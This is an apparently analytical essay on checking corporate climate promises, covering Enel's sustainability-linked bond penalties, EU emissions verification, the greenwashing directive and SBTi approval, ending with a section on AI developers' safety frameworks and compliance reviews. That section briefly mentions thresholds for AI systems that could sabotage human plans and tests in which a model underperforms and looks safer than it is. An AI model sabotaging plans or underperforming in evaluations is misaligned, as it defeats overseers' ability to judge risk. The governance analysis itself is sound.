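The extra interest is small for Enel. While all ten bonds were outstanding, it came to about €25 million a year, less than 2% of the interest Enel's financing subsidiary paid in 2023. TwentyFour Asset Management did not expect it to affect Enel's credit materially.

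The penalty also depends on when each bond matures. Enel paid only one year of extra interest, about €3 million, on the €1.25 billion bond due in November 2025. It will pay six years of extra interest, almost €19 million, on the bond of the same size due in June 2030. A company that wants to look committed at little risk can therefore set the test date close to the maturity date.

The penalty is also the same however far the company misses its target. Enel's power stations emitted 32.7 million tonnes in 2023, about 2.45 million more than they would have at the target of 148 grams. Enel paid €83 million, or roughly €34 for each excess tonne. If it had stayed at 229 grams, it would have paid only about €5 a tonne. Once a company knows it will miss, the bond gives it no further reason to cut emissions that year.

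Enel's loans also depended on the target. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the total debt affected at more than $26 billion. But the rate on the loans rose by only 0.05 percentage points, according to Financial Post's *Enel Faces Higher Rate on €13.5 Billion Loan After Emission Miss*. Even if Enel had borrowed the full €13.5 billion available under its largest facility, the increase would have cost it less than €7 million a year. The article calls this the first sustainability-linked loan known to face such a penalty, in a market where most terms are private. BNN Bloomberg reports that this market is more than five times the size of the one for sustainability-linked bonds, so the checks outsiders can see may be unusual.

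Investors seem to have been pleased. MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB)* (2024) reports that the affected bonds outperformed by 10 to 20 basis points after the news, because their prices had only partly reflected the extra interest. The extra interest gives bondholders a good reason to notice a missed target, which the shareholders and journalists who overlooked most of the failures in 2020 lacked, but it also gives them less reason to want the company to succeed. IPE quotes one investor who worried that such payouts could weaken companies' motivation.

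Whether a penalty is too small also depends on how much interest the company saved by attaching a climate target to the bond. Suppose investors accept 0.1 percentage points less interest a year for eight years because of the target. If the company misses the target and pays 0.25 points more for each of the last two years, it saves 0.8% of the amount borrowed and pays 0.5% in penalties, so it still gains 0.3%. Enel's published terms don't show how much interest it would have paid on the same bonds without targets, so we can't tell from them whether Enel gained this way.

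### How the EU checks emissions

The EU Emissions Trading System covers power stations, large factories, and airlines and ships on certain routes. EU law caps their total emissions by limiting the number of allowances, each of which permits one tonne. Companies buy allowances at auction, trade them, or receive some for free.

The yearly check on a factory runs roughly as follows.

1. The operator measures its emissions under a monitoring plan that a public authority has approved. It usually multiplies the fuel and materials it used by standard or measured carbon contents, though some sites measure the gases in the chimney.
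2. An accredited verifier examines the figures, normally visits the site, and gives reasonable assurance. At sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, the verifier treats an error of 2% as material. At smaller ones the threshold is 5%.
3. The operator submits the verified report by the end of March. If it doesn't, the authority can estimate the emissions itself.
4. By the end of September, the operator surrenders one allowance for each tonne it emitted in the previous year.

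An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each missing one, a figure that rises with inflation. It still has to surrender the missing allowances afterwards, so it can't just pay the penalty instead. Authorities also publish the operator's name.

None of this tests whether a company met its own target. The hypothetical German manufacturer promised to cut its emissions to 790,000 tonnes and ended up at 890,000. If all its sites are in the trading system, a verifier confirms the 890,000 tonnes, the manufacturer surrenders 890,000 allowances, and it has complied in full. It may have had to buy the last 100,000 allowances, but no official asks what it promised. If it had cut its emissions to 790,000 tonnes but surrendered only 690,000 allowances, it would have met its target and still owed a penalty of at least €10 million.

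The data are still useful for checking targets. The EU publishes verified emissions for each site in the system, so an outsider could add up the emissions from the manufacturer's European factories and compare the total with its sustainability report. The comparison would leave out factories elsewhere in the world, most small sites, and nearly everything in scope 3, because the system doesn't cover them.

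### Promises to consumers

Directive 2024/825 is the only one of the three that deals specifically with climate promises. It amends the EU's law on unfair commercial practices and has applied since 27 September 2026, according to Clancy's *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (2026).

According to the law firm De Brauw (2026), a company that makes a claim about future environmental performance must back it with clear, objective, publicly available and verifiable commitments. It must set these out in a "detailed and realistic implementation plan" with measurable, time-bound targets. An independent third-party expert must regularly verify the plan, and the company must make the findings available. A claim that does not meet these requirements counts as misleading if it is likely to affect consumers' decisions.

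A clothing shop that advertises "half the emissions by 2030" needs more than an SBTi-validated target, because the validator doesn't assess whether the company's plan is realistic. The rule itself refers to an expert verifying the plan, but the directive's preamble states that the expert should also be able to monitor the company's progress towards its targets.

The rule does not define "regularly", which could mean every year or every three years. It does not require a particular level of assurance, and it covers claims made to consumers, so a target that appears only in a report for investors may not be covered. It also does not directly penalise a missed target, so a shop that falls behind, publishes the expert's findings and stops advertising the promise may have done everything the law requires.

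National authorities and courts enforce the directive, and penalties differ between countries. When several authorities act together against a cross-border infringement, EU law requires the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. Such a fine could far exceed what Enel paid. No fine under the new rule appears to have become public in its first ten weeks. In *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, the EEB, an environmental federation, welcomed the law and urged governments to apply it promptly.

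Companies may also struggle to know what will satisfy a court. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) reported in August that they would have no clear way to prove their environmental claims. The Council of the EU (2024) had earlier backed a separate proposal for verifiers to check many claims before companies used them. Without such checks, the first real guidance on future claims may come from lawsuits.

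### Do penalties lead to easier targets?

A company that chooses its own target, and pays if it misses, has a reason to choose a lower one. Suppose a company expects to cut its emissions by between 35% and 45%, with every outcome in that range equally likely. If it promises 42%, it has a 70% chance of missing. If it promises 36%, the chance is 10%. With a penalty of €20 million, the lower promise saves it €12 million on average, without any further cut in emissions.

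Enel offers some evidence that companies tie bonds to targets they already meet. In February 2025, it sold a €750 million bond due in 2028 whose interest rate would rise if its power stations emitted more than 130 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2025. They had emitted 101 grams in 2024, so emissions per kilowatt-hour could have risen by more than a quarter without raising the rate. A second bond in the same sale set a limit of 115 grams for 2027, also above the 2024 level. Enel Finance International's annual report lists both limits and the emissions results.

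Enel also lowered its 2030 target for the renewable share of its generating capacity, from 85% in its report for 2022 to 80% in the next report. It used the 80% figure in a bond it sold in January 2024.

But the penalty may not be to blame. Enel first tied a bond to the 130-gram limit in February 2023, when its latest annual figure was 229 grams. The limit was demanding then and became easy because Enel's emissions fell so fast. When Enel lowered its renewables target, it also cut its building programme, possibly for commercial reasons. The third bond in the February 2025 sale requires Enel to reach 72 grams by 2030, 29% below the 2024 level.

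The target Enel missed, however, was 148 grams, and Enel attached a penalty to it even though the SBTi's pathway would have allowed 246. Enel may have chosen the figure because it had already announced it in its business plan and wanted credit for it. Or the penalty, 0.25 percentage points, may have been too small to make Enel choose a safer target. If so, a larger penalty would have made the promise more serious but might also have led Enel to promise less. One company's bonds can't show which effect is larger.

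Companies can also stop making such promises. Enel Finance International wrote in its 2025 annual report that the group "no longer needs to resort" to financing tied to specific sustainability targets, because its business model is now sustainable. The report describes no such targets for the $4.5 billion of bonds the company sold in September 2025. The share of its debt linked to such targets fell from 74% to 68% that year. The stated reason may well be the real one, since Enel had easily beaten its latest emissions targets. Still, a company can stop using such financing just when its remaining targets would start to constrain it.

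The EU consumer law gives companies a similar reason to set modest targets. An expert can more easily call a plan realistic if its target is modest, and the directive sets no minimum cut. A shop could promise a 10% cut, publish a sound plan, pass every check and keep advertising the promise. It could also avoid the cost of an expert by making no claims about the future.

The trading system mostly avoids this problem, because companies don't set the limit. A cement maker can't reduce its bill by promising less. It can lobby for a looser overall limit or more free allowances, but it has to persuade legislators.

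For bonds and advertising, someone still has to judge whether the target is any good. The opinion given before a bond is issued is supposed to do this, but it is only as strict as its benchmark. Moody's treated the match between Enel's targets for 2024 to 2026 and the SBTi's pathway as further evidence of high ambition. That pathway had allowed Enel 246 grams in 2023, so matching it a year or two later was probably not difficult. Comparing the target with the company's most recent emissions at the date of each new bond would have better tested whether the penalty could ever apply.

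### The limits of verifying scope 3

These checks work best for emissions a company can measure at its own sites. Scope 3 emissions are harder to check, even when the company has good data. Emissions from the gas Enel sells should be among the easier Scope 3 cases, because Enel knows how much gas it sold and needs only a factor to convert that into emissions.

Yet Enel reported 22.9 million tonnes from this source for 2022, a figure covered by KPMG's assurance report, and a year later revised it to 20.6 million because the conversion factors had changed. Both figures were for the same amount of gas burned by its customers. The revision meant that Enel had met its 2025 target of 20.9 million tonnes three years early, instead of still having 2 million tonnes to cut.

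Both reports also give 2017 base-year emissions as 25.3 million tonnes. The reported cut since 2017 therefore roughly doubled, from about 9% to about 19%.

A similar revision reversed the trend in another Enel indicator, which combines its own power stations with electricity it buys from others and resells. The report for 2022 showed this indicator rising from 203 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2021 to 218 in 2022. After Enel updated the emission factors for national electricity systems, the next report showed it falling from 212 to 210 over the same period. The figures for Enel's own power stations in those years did not change.

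A company could owe millions, or escape owing them, because a table of average emission factors was revised. Even careful assurance doesn't prevent this, because it checks that the company applied its method correctly to the data it had and doesn't keep the method fixed for the next ten years. A bond contract or a target could address this by requiring the same factors for the base year and the target year, or a new base-year figure whenever the factors change.

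For most other companies the data are worse. A clothing retailer may estimate the emissions from a shirt by multiplying what it paid by the industry's average emissions per dollar. A verifier can check the invoice and the multiplication, but the estimate will fall whenever the retailer negotiates a lower price, and it won't show any reduction from the supplier replacing its coal boiler.

Better figures have to come from suppliers, which is expensive. In an invented example, a retailer with 2,000 suppliers and a basic check costing €5,000 each would face a bill of €10 million a year. Costs like this explain why companies object to strict verification of scope 3. Suppliers could spread the cost by having one set of figures checked for all their customers, and a retailer could start with the few dozen factories that produce most of its emissions. Emissions from the many small suppliers would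 still be estimated, so a penalty tied to the total would often punish or reward the retailer for errors in those estimates.

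## Is approving a target without checking adherence a form of delegation?

The SBTi decides which targets carry its approval but has almost no authority over whether companies meet them. This counts as a limited form of delegation under a broad definition, but several stricter definitions exclude it because no government gave the SBTi its powers. Either way, people tend to trust a promise more when an outsider is involved, and they may assume that the outsider has powers it lacks.

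### Obligation, precision and delegation

The broad definition comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000). *The Concept of Legalization* uses three dimensions to describe how law-like an international agreement is, whether or not a central power enforces it. Obligation is how far a rule or commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how far they have let third parties carry out the agreement, interpret its rules in particular cases, settle disputes and sometimes write new rules.

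An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, is also binding, but its ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" is vague and leaves courts and agencies to work out what it covers.

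The framework was designed for agreements between states, so it applies to corporate targets only by analogy. Because international law doesn't bind a brewery to its 42% target, obligation here has to mean how firmly the company has committed itself, whether by contract, under a scheme's rules or only in a public statement.

Abbott and colleagues rank the signs of delegation on two scales. They use "moderate" for administrative and operational powers, such as those of many UN agencies. They don't define the boundary between high and low, so the bands in this table are approximate.

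| Delegation | Dispute resolution | Rule making and implementation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Courts with binding decisions; binding arbitration | Binding regulations, with central enforcement or a right to opt out |
| Moderate | Non-binding arbitration; conciliation and mediation | Binding internal policies; coordination standards; draft treaties; monitoring and publicity |
| Low | Organised bargaining; purely political bargaining | Recommendations; confidential monitoring; statements of principle; a forum for negotiations |

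The SBTi falls somewhere around the middle of the delegation scale for rule making. Its criteria are voluntary, but a company that wants approval must meet them, and the SBTi publishes the result. Under Version 1, it falls near the bottom for dispute resolution, because nobody decides whether a company has met its target.

Abbott and colleagues also sort agreements into eight combinations of high and low obligation, precision and delegation. Technical standards are low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation. Agenda 21, a detailed but non-binding 1992 UN plan for sustainable development, has the same obligation and precision but moderate delegation, because UN agencies help carry it out. The SBTi falls between the two on delegation. It publishes a precise, voluntary standard, but it also judges individual companies against that standard, which the publisher of a technical standard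 need not do.

The answer depends on whether anyone has the power to decide that a company has broken its promise, not on how often companies meet their targets or how weak the targets are. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can investigate whether delegation improves it, which means a court that governments ignore still has delegated authority. They also separate delegation from how demanding the rules are, so Shein's undemanding target is not evidence that the SBTi lacks authority.

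### Five functions of a third party

In *Private Environmental Governance*, Vandenbergh (2013) describes private governance as the pursuit of public ends through private standards, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution. The SBTi's main activity, assessing a company's target before the company has acted on it, is a fifth function missing from this list.

| Function | SBTi, Version 1 | SBTi, Version 2 |
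|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The SBTi writes the criteria for targets | Same |
| Judging whether a commitment meets it | A validator approves or refuses the target | A validation body recognised by the SBTi does this |
| Monitoring conduct | Companies publish their own reports | Companies do the same each year, and a validation body reviews their own assessment at the end of the cycle |
| Ruling on breach | Nobody | A validation body rules on reporting failures, but the minimum for progress is still to come |
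| Imposing a consequence | No set consequence for a miss | Unresolved reporting failures block new targets; too little progress should eventually do so too |

The SBTi decides what counts as an acceptable target, while the company writes the target itself and chooses details such as the base year. A company can therefore miss its target without breaking any SBTi rule, as happened with the manufacturer that delivered 52% of its promised cut.

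*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) describes monitoring powers that range from voluntary reporting to mandatory on-site inspections. It also distinguishes bodies that can only collect and distribute information from bodies that can declare a state to be in or out of compliance. Version 2 moves the SBTi towards collecting and distributing information about each company. It doesn't give anyone the right to inspect a factory, and it doesn't yet let a validation body declare that a company has made too little progress.

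The SBTi can approve a company's target but cannot rule on whether the company has breached it, which looks odd next to international treaties. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often dispute resolution.

Part of the explanation is that when one country breaks a trade agreement, another loses sales and has a reason to complain. When a company misses its climate target, the harm is spread across the whole world, and nobody has a contract with the company that would let them bring a case. A scheme for climate targets therefore has to create a reason for someone to ask for a ruling, whereas under a trade agreement the lost sales already provide one.

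### The case that approval is delegation

Approval takes away a company's power to certify itself. A company can still pick a number, hire a friendly consultant and call the result science-based, but it can't claim the SBTi's approval for it. Version 2 also requires companies to follow the SBTi's rules on what they may claim about their targets and progress, once those rules are available.

SBTi can refuse to validate targets, so it doesn't simply endorse whatever companies submit. It currently doesn't validate targets from companies that produce oil, gas or coal, even if they promise a 90% cut, because it hasn't finished a method for the sector. There are exceptions, including for companies that earn less than half their revenue from selling or distributing fossil fuels.

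The SBTi can also change its criteria after a company has joined, and the five-yearly review may then require a stricter target. The company agreed to this process without knowing the later criteria, so the SBTi does much more than give an opinion on a single document. As an outside body, it partly controls what the company must promise next to stay in the scheme.

Bradley and Kelley also count a grant of authority to issue advisory opinions or non-binding resolutions as delegation, as long as states made the grant. They treat legal force as affecting the extent of the delegation.

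Approval also serves one of the usual purposes of delegation. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, say that states delegate to make their commitments credible, to get information that others might not share, and to reduce the effort of making decisions. SBTi approval saves an investor with shares in 300 companies much of that effort, because the investor can use it instead of comparing each company's target with a climate pathway. Approval does much less to make commitments credible, because a company that later finds its target inconvenient faces little resistance from the SBTi.

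### The case that it is not

Critics could reply that companies choose to apply, can leave, supply the data themselves and receive no ruling when they miss their targets. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

Voluntary application is weak evidence against delegation. Governments also choose whether to join treaties, and Abbott and colleagues place courts whose jurisdiction depends on consent near the top of their scale of delegation. Similarly, two companies that choose arbitration delegate some authority to the arbitrator.

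The right to leave is also compatible with delegation. Most arms control agreements let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and many other treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period. The timing matters more than the right itself, because a decision-maker has little power over a company that can leave just before an unwelcome decision. A company that did badly in its first cycle under Version 2 could let its targets expire and never ask for new ones.

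Leaving may get harder, though. *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape* (Becker, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of the net zero guidance documents it reviewed, published up to early 2024, recommended setting a science-based target, though that doesn't always mean one approved by the SBTi. But if customers, lenders and campaigns all ask for such a target, a company that leaves will have to explain itself to them as well as to the SBTi.

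The objection about data is stronger. *Formal and Real Authority*, an economics paper, describes a boss who has the formal right to decide on every project but no time to learn about them, so she rubber-stamps her subordinates' proposals and they hold the real authority. A validator has a similar problem with base-year emissions, which the company knows and the validator doesn't check. It is much better placed to judge the size of the cut, because anyone with the pathway can work out whether 42% is enough. The problem will be worse at the end of a cycle under Version 2, when a company explains why it fell short and holds most of the evidence about what it could have done.

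The hardest objection to answer is that the validator never rules on whether companies meet their targets, but this shows only that the delegation is incomplete. A city might have officials who approve the plans for every new building but no inspectors who check the finished ones. The officials would still have real authority, since they could reject a plan with no fire escape, but their approval wouldn't guarantee that the finished building has one.

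### What does a "no" change, and when?

One way to test both arguments is to ask what happens when the third party says no. The earlier hypothetical example of the German manufacturer shows the difference.

Suppose the manufacturer first proposes a 10% cut and the validator rejects it. The manufacturer then can't appear on the SBTi's dashboard as having a validated target or claim SBTi approval in a tender. It can still publish the 10% target on its website and keep running its furnaces as before. The city official in the example above has more power, because refusing a plan usually stops construction.

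The manufacturer then raises its promise from 10% to 21% and gets its approval. The SBTi has had a real effect by changing what the company says it will do. But the change takes the company little effort at this stage, because it only has to revise a number and has not yet ordered a furnace or closed a production line.

Five years later, the manufacturer has delivered 52% of the cut. Under Version 1, nobody can reject that result. Under Version 2, a validation body can reject incomplete paperwork, but whether it can reject the 52% depends on the promised minimum for progress.

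A refusal at this stage would be much harder to deal with because the company can't go back and cut its emissions, so the prospect of one would have more influence beforehand. A manager who knows that a bad result will lose the company its approval has a reason to order the furnace in the second year. Only the prospect of this later refusal gives the company a reason to keep its promise, though an early refusal can improve the promise itself.

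If the manufacturer had tied a bond to the same target, a verifier would report 890,000 tonnes and the interest rate would go up. The verifier wouldn't have to express disapproval, because the contract already sets the consequence of that figure, and the company can't leave the contract just because the figure is bad.

By this test, the SBTi controls entry to a list of approved targets under Version 1, and Version 2 also gives it some control over who can stay on the list. Neither version gives it direct power over emissions, although being listed may be valuable enough to influence them. Abbott and colleagues note that international agencies can enforce rules by granting or refusing benefits, such as loans or technical assistance. SBTi approval is also such a benefit, though a smaller one than a loan.

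### Who gave the SBTi its authority?

Other theories pay more attention to where authority comes from, and they disagree about whether the SBTi has any delegated authority at all.

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) uses principal-agent theory, in which a principal grants an agent limited authority to act on its behalf and can take that authority back. The power to end a relationship isn't enough, so the US Congress isn't the president's principal just because it can remove a president by impeachment. It becomes one when it authorises the president to design environmental regulations for it and keeps the right to revoke that power.

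The SBTi has no obvious principal under this definition. A company can end its own involvement, but it didn't give the SBTi the power to write criteria and can't take that power away. Investors and customers rely on the approvals, but they didn't grant that power and can't revoke it either. The organisations that helped build the SBTi are better candidates, if they can still change or withdraw its mandate.

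The theory better fits the SBTi's relationship with validation bodies. Under Version 2, the SBTi recognises these bodies to assess companies. If it can also withdraw that recognition, the SBTi is the principal and the validation bodies are its agents. Hawkins and colleagues warn that agents can shirk or drift towards their own preferences, and both could happen here. A validation body could do too little work on each file, or it could read the criteria generously to keep companies happy.

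For Bradley and Kelley, international delegation requires a grant of authority from two or more states to an international body, so a non-governmental organisation that does similar work without such a grant isn't exercising delegated authority. Hooghe and Marks also define delegation as a grant by member states. The United Nations Global Compact helped build the SBTi, but that isn't a grant of powers by governments, so the SBTi wouldn't qualify under either definition.

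The SBTi's private judgements would become delegated ones, without the SBTi doing anything differently, if public authorities made its criteria mandatory. Bradley and Kelley give the example of the International Accounting Standards Board, an independent and privately funded body whose standards EU member states must follow. A similar decision about SBTi criteria is plausible. Becker and colleagues say that voluntary rules increasingly inform regulation on disclosure, procurement and transition planning. McGivern and colleagues report that more than 40 jurisdictions have adopted or use the disclosure standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister body of the accounting board.

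*Rethinking Private Authority* (Green 2014) offers the most natural description of the SBTi. Green separates delegated authority, which states hand to private actors, from entrepreneurial authority, where private actors write rules and persuade others to adopt them. She finds that states have delegated to private actors steadily but on a small scale over the past fifty years, mostly to help carry out treaties. Her example of delegated authority is the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that credited emissions cuts in developing countries, and her example of entrepreneurial authority is the GHG Protocol, which the SBTi relies on.

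The SBTi looks entrepreneurial too. Its founders wrote rules, and thousands of companies decided they were worth following. Green's chapter *A Theory of Private Authority* argues that people accept such rules largely because experts can offer them something useful. This fits approval well, since comparing a target with a climate pathway takes specialist knowledge and a company gains from having a credible specialist do it. It may also explain why authority is easier to build at the approval stage. Companies will seek out an expert who can confirm that their plans are ambitious, but have less reason to invite one to announce that they have failed.

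The disagreement between Green and the principal-agent theorists matters because the two kinds of authority have different checks. A principal can replace an agent that performs badly. With entrepreneurial authority, the main check is that people can stop following the rules. For the SBTi, this check could weaken the criteria, since companies can leave if the criteria become too strict, while most of the people who would suffer from lax criteria aren't members.

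*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) avoids much of the argument about delegation by looking at what each party does. It describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target, which here means the company that has to follow the rule. Intermediaries can offer expertise, help with implementation, monitor behaviour or build trust. A body that approves plans can still count as an intermediary even if it never monitors anyone.

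In its own system, the SBTi is the regulator, companies are the regulated parties, and the intermediaries are validation bodies, which apply the criteria, and assurance firms, which check the data. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Enriching the RIT Framework*, stress that it matters who chooses intermediaries and how. The SBTi decides which validation bodies to recognise, but each company hires the firm that checks its emissions figures, and so picks the intermediary best placed to observe its conduct. This weakness isn't unique to the SBTi, since companies that issue sustainability-linked bonds also pick their verifiers.

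These accounts differ mainly on whether a private body can hold delegated authority without a grant from states. None of them gives a reason to think that approval includes the power to rule on a missed target. An investor can therefore decide how much to trust a target without settling what counts as delegation. A government that wants to build SBTi approval into law does have to settle that question, because it would be granting authority and would have to decide how to supervise its use.

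### Scoring the five functions

The scores below are the author's illustration and don't come from any of the works above. A function gets 0 points if the company keeps it or nobody performs it, 1 if an outsider has a limited or advisory role, and 2 if the company doesn't control the decision.

| Function | SBTi, Version 1 | SBTi, Version 2 | Sustainability-linked bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | 2 | 2 | 0 |
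| Judging whether a commitment meets it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring conduct | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ruling on breach | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Imposing a consequence | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **4** | **7** | **7** |

The bond scores zero for writing the rule because the company chooses its own target. It scores 1 point for judging the commitment because a firm such as Moody's may give an opinion, but a poor opinion doesn't stop the sale. It scores full marks for the rest because a verifier reports every year, the reported figure determines whether the company missed its target, and the interest rate rises under the contract if it did. The bondholders who receive the extra interest aren't neutral, but the company can't overrule the result.

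Version 2 gets 1 point for each of the last three functions, which is generous. Giving no credit for ruling on breach until the minimum progress criteria exist would lower the total to 6. If those criteria set a strict minimum, the total could rise to 8 or 9.

Version 2 and the bond have the same total but nearly opposite weaknesses. A company with a bond could set a target it has already met and have it checked perfectly every year, while a company under Version 2 could set a demanding target, miss it by half and possibly carry on. Adding up the points treats these as equally good, but careful monitoring can't make up for a target that requires nothing new.

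It is more useful to split the total between the first two functions, which concern whether a commitment is adequate, and the other three, which concern whether the company keeps it.

| | SBTi, Version 1 | SBTi, Version 2 | Sustainability-linked bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, out of 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Adherence, out of 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

These points measure who decides, regardless of how well they decide. Version 1 gets 4 out of 4 for adequacy even though it approved Shein's target. The bond gets 2 points for its consequence whether the penalty is €83 million or far less.

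The scores also show that different organisations can share the work. Suppose a company issues a bond whose interest rate depends on whether it meets its SBTi-approved target. The SBTi writes the criteria and judges the target, a verifier checks whether the company meets it, and the contract sets the consequences. The better scores from each row add up to 10 out of 10. Abbott and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at the World Bank, whose environmental policies become legally binding when the bank writes them into a loan agreement.

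Approving a target without checking adherence can be a reasonable division of labour, as long as somebody else does the checking. Enel had a contract that provided for this at its power stations, although it chose a stricter limit than the SBTi's pathway required. If a company has an approved target under Version 1 but no such contract, nobody checks whether it meets the target.

### Why best efforts lowers obligation and not delegation

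Version 2 calls for companies to pursue their targets on a best-efforts basis. This weakens a company's promise but doesn't take power away from a third party.

Suppose a company signs a loan contract in which it promises to cut its emissions by 21%, and an arbitrator settles any dispute. If the company instead promised only to make its best efforts to reach 21%, the obligation would be weaker, because it could miss the target without breaching the contract. Delegation would be just as high, because the arbitrator could still hear evidence and make a binding decision.

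Treaties contain similar wording. International Monetary Fund rules require members to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. The UN climate convention requires countries to act on emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. Abbott and colleagues treat such phrases as softening an obligation and measure delegation separately.

A promise to make best efforts is also less precise than a promise of a 21% cut. The difference is like the one Abbott and colleagues draw between a ban on reckless driving and a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. Lawmakers decide in advance what the speed limit forbids, whereas a court usually decides afterwards what counted as reckless.

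Who benefits from the vagueness depends on whether anyone has the authority to interpret the rule. If nobody does, the people it applies to usually interpret it themselves. A company would then judge its own efforts, and would rarely find them inadequate. But if an outsider has that authority, vague wording gives the outsider more power. When governments negotiated the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pushed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime because it wanted to limit the court's authority.

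The SBTi now faces the same choice in its unpublished Assurance Manual. With a fixed percentage, a validation body would do little more than compare two numbers, while a requirement to show "credible action" would mean judging the company's efforts. If the manual gives validation bodies the power and the evidence to make that judgement, and to refuse new targets when a company's action isn't credible, a best-efforts promise could involve more delegation than the firmer-sounding promises companies made under Version 1.

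## What does this mean for safety thresholds at AI developers?

Some AI developers make public promises, similar to corporate climate targets, about dangerous capabilities in their models. In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its most advanced models for, and what safeguards it will add, or at what point it will stop, once a model has them. The level that triggers a safeguard is called a capability threshold.

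A developer can set a threshold in the wrong place, so that safeguards arrive after a model has become dangerous. It can also set a sensible threshold and then skip the tests, or release the model anyway. Adequacy and adherence are therefore separate questions here too, but the outside checks are almost the reverse of the SBTi's. Nobody has to approve a developer's thresholds before it adopts them, while several laws and reviews deal with whether it follows its own rules.

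### What a developer promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for AI systems that could sabotage human plans, for automated research, and for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2).

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
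|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | The model can replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team |
| Anthropic's own plan | Filters on requests, vetting for exemptions, and protection against theft of the model | At least the same protections for a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| Its recommendation for the whole industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | A similar argument that holds even against well-resourced attackers |

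Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Until February 2026, it had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors.

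Like the SBTi's best-efforts rule, this change makes a promise less binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and accepts that the company had allowed people to think otherwise. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep, but it also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

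### What the law checks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but the state doesn't set or approve them, so it is mostly up to the developer to decide whether they are adequate. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which could include a misleading statement about compliance. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

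New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must regularly assess both whether their framework is adequate and whether they have adhered to it, and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. They also need independent evaluators to test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. Developers still make the first judgement on both questions, but under the AI Act the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines.

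Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, states that the company deals with these laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What a compliance review would examine

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) argues for having an independent outsider assess whether a developer follows its safety framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the developer's implementation of it are good enough for the risks.

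Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release, have its biology filters running on the first day, and get a named executive to approve the launch. A reviewer could check the dates on the test records, the filter settings and the signature. The reviewer wouldn't have to judge whether the tests were any good, which makes the review easier but also means a developer could pass with useless tests.

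Choosing a reviewer is harder for safety thresholds than for an emissions inventory. An accounting firm knows how to test records and interview staff but may not notice that a biology test was badly designed. A specialist AI evaluator would notice but may depend on developers for access to their next models. A joint team could provide both skills but would cost more.

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews cost money, could expose sensitive information and could damage a developer's reputation, but they think practices from other industries can reduce these problems. The risk to reputation could also keep the worst developers out of a voluntary scheme. Homewood and colleagues also discuss how a finding of noncompliance should affect development and release. The SBTi has not fully settled the similar question of what should happen when a company misses its target.

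Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, both committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Under its current policy, Anthropic will commission one roughly every year. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings.

Anthropic's review of its own first year gives an idea of what an outsider might find. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes four ways in which it had fallen short by October 2024:

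- It completed a round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.
- It didn't design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay, but the missing techniques could matter more, because a model that performs below its best in a test looks safer than it is. Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. That reason is sensible, but an outside reviewer could have judged better than Anthropic whether the rule or the company needed to change.

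### Reviews of the evidence

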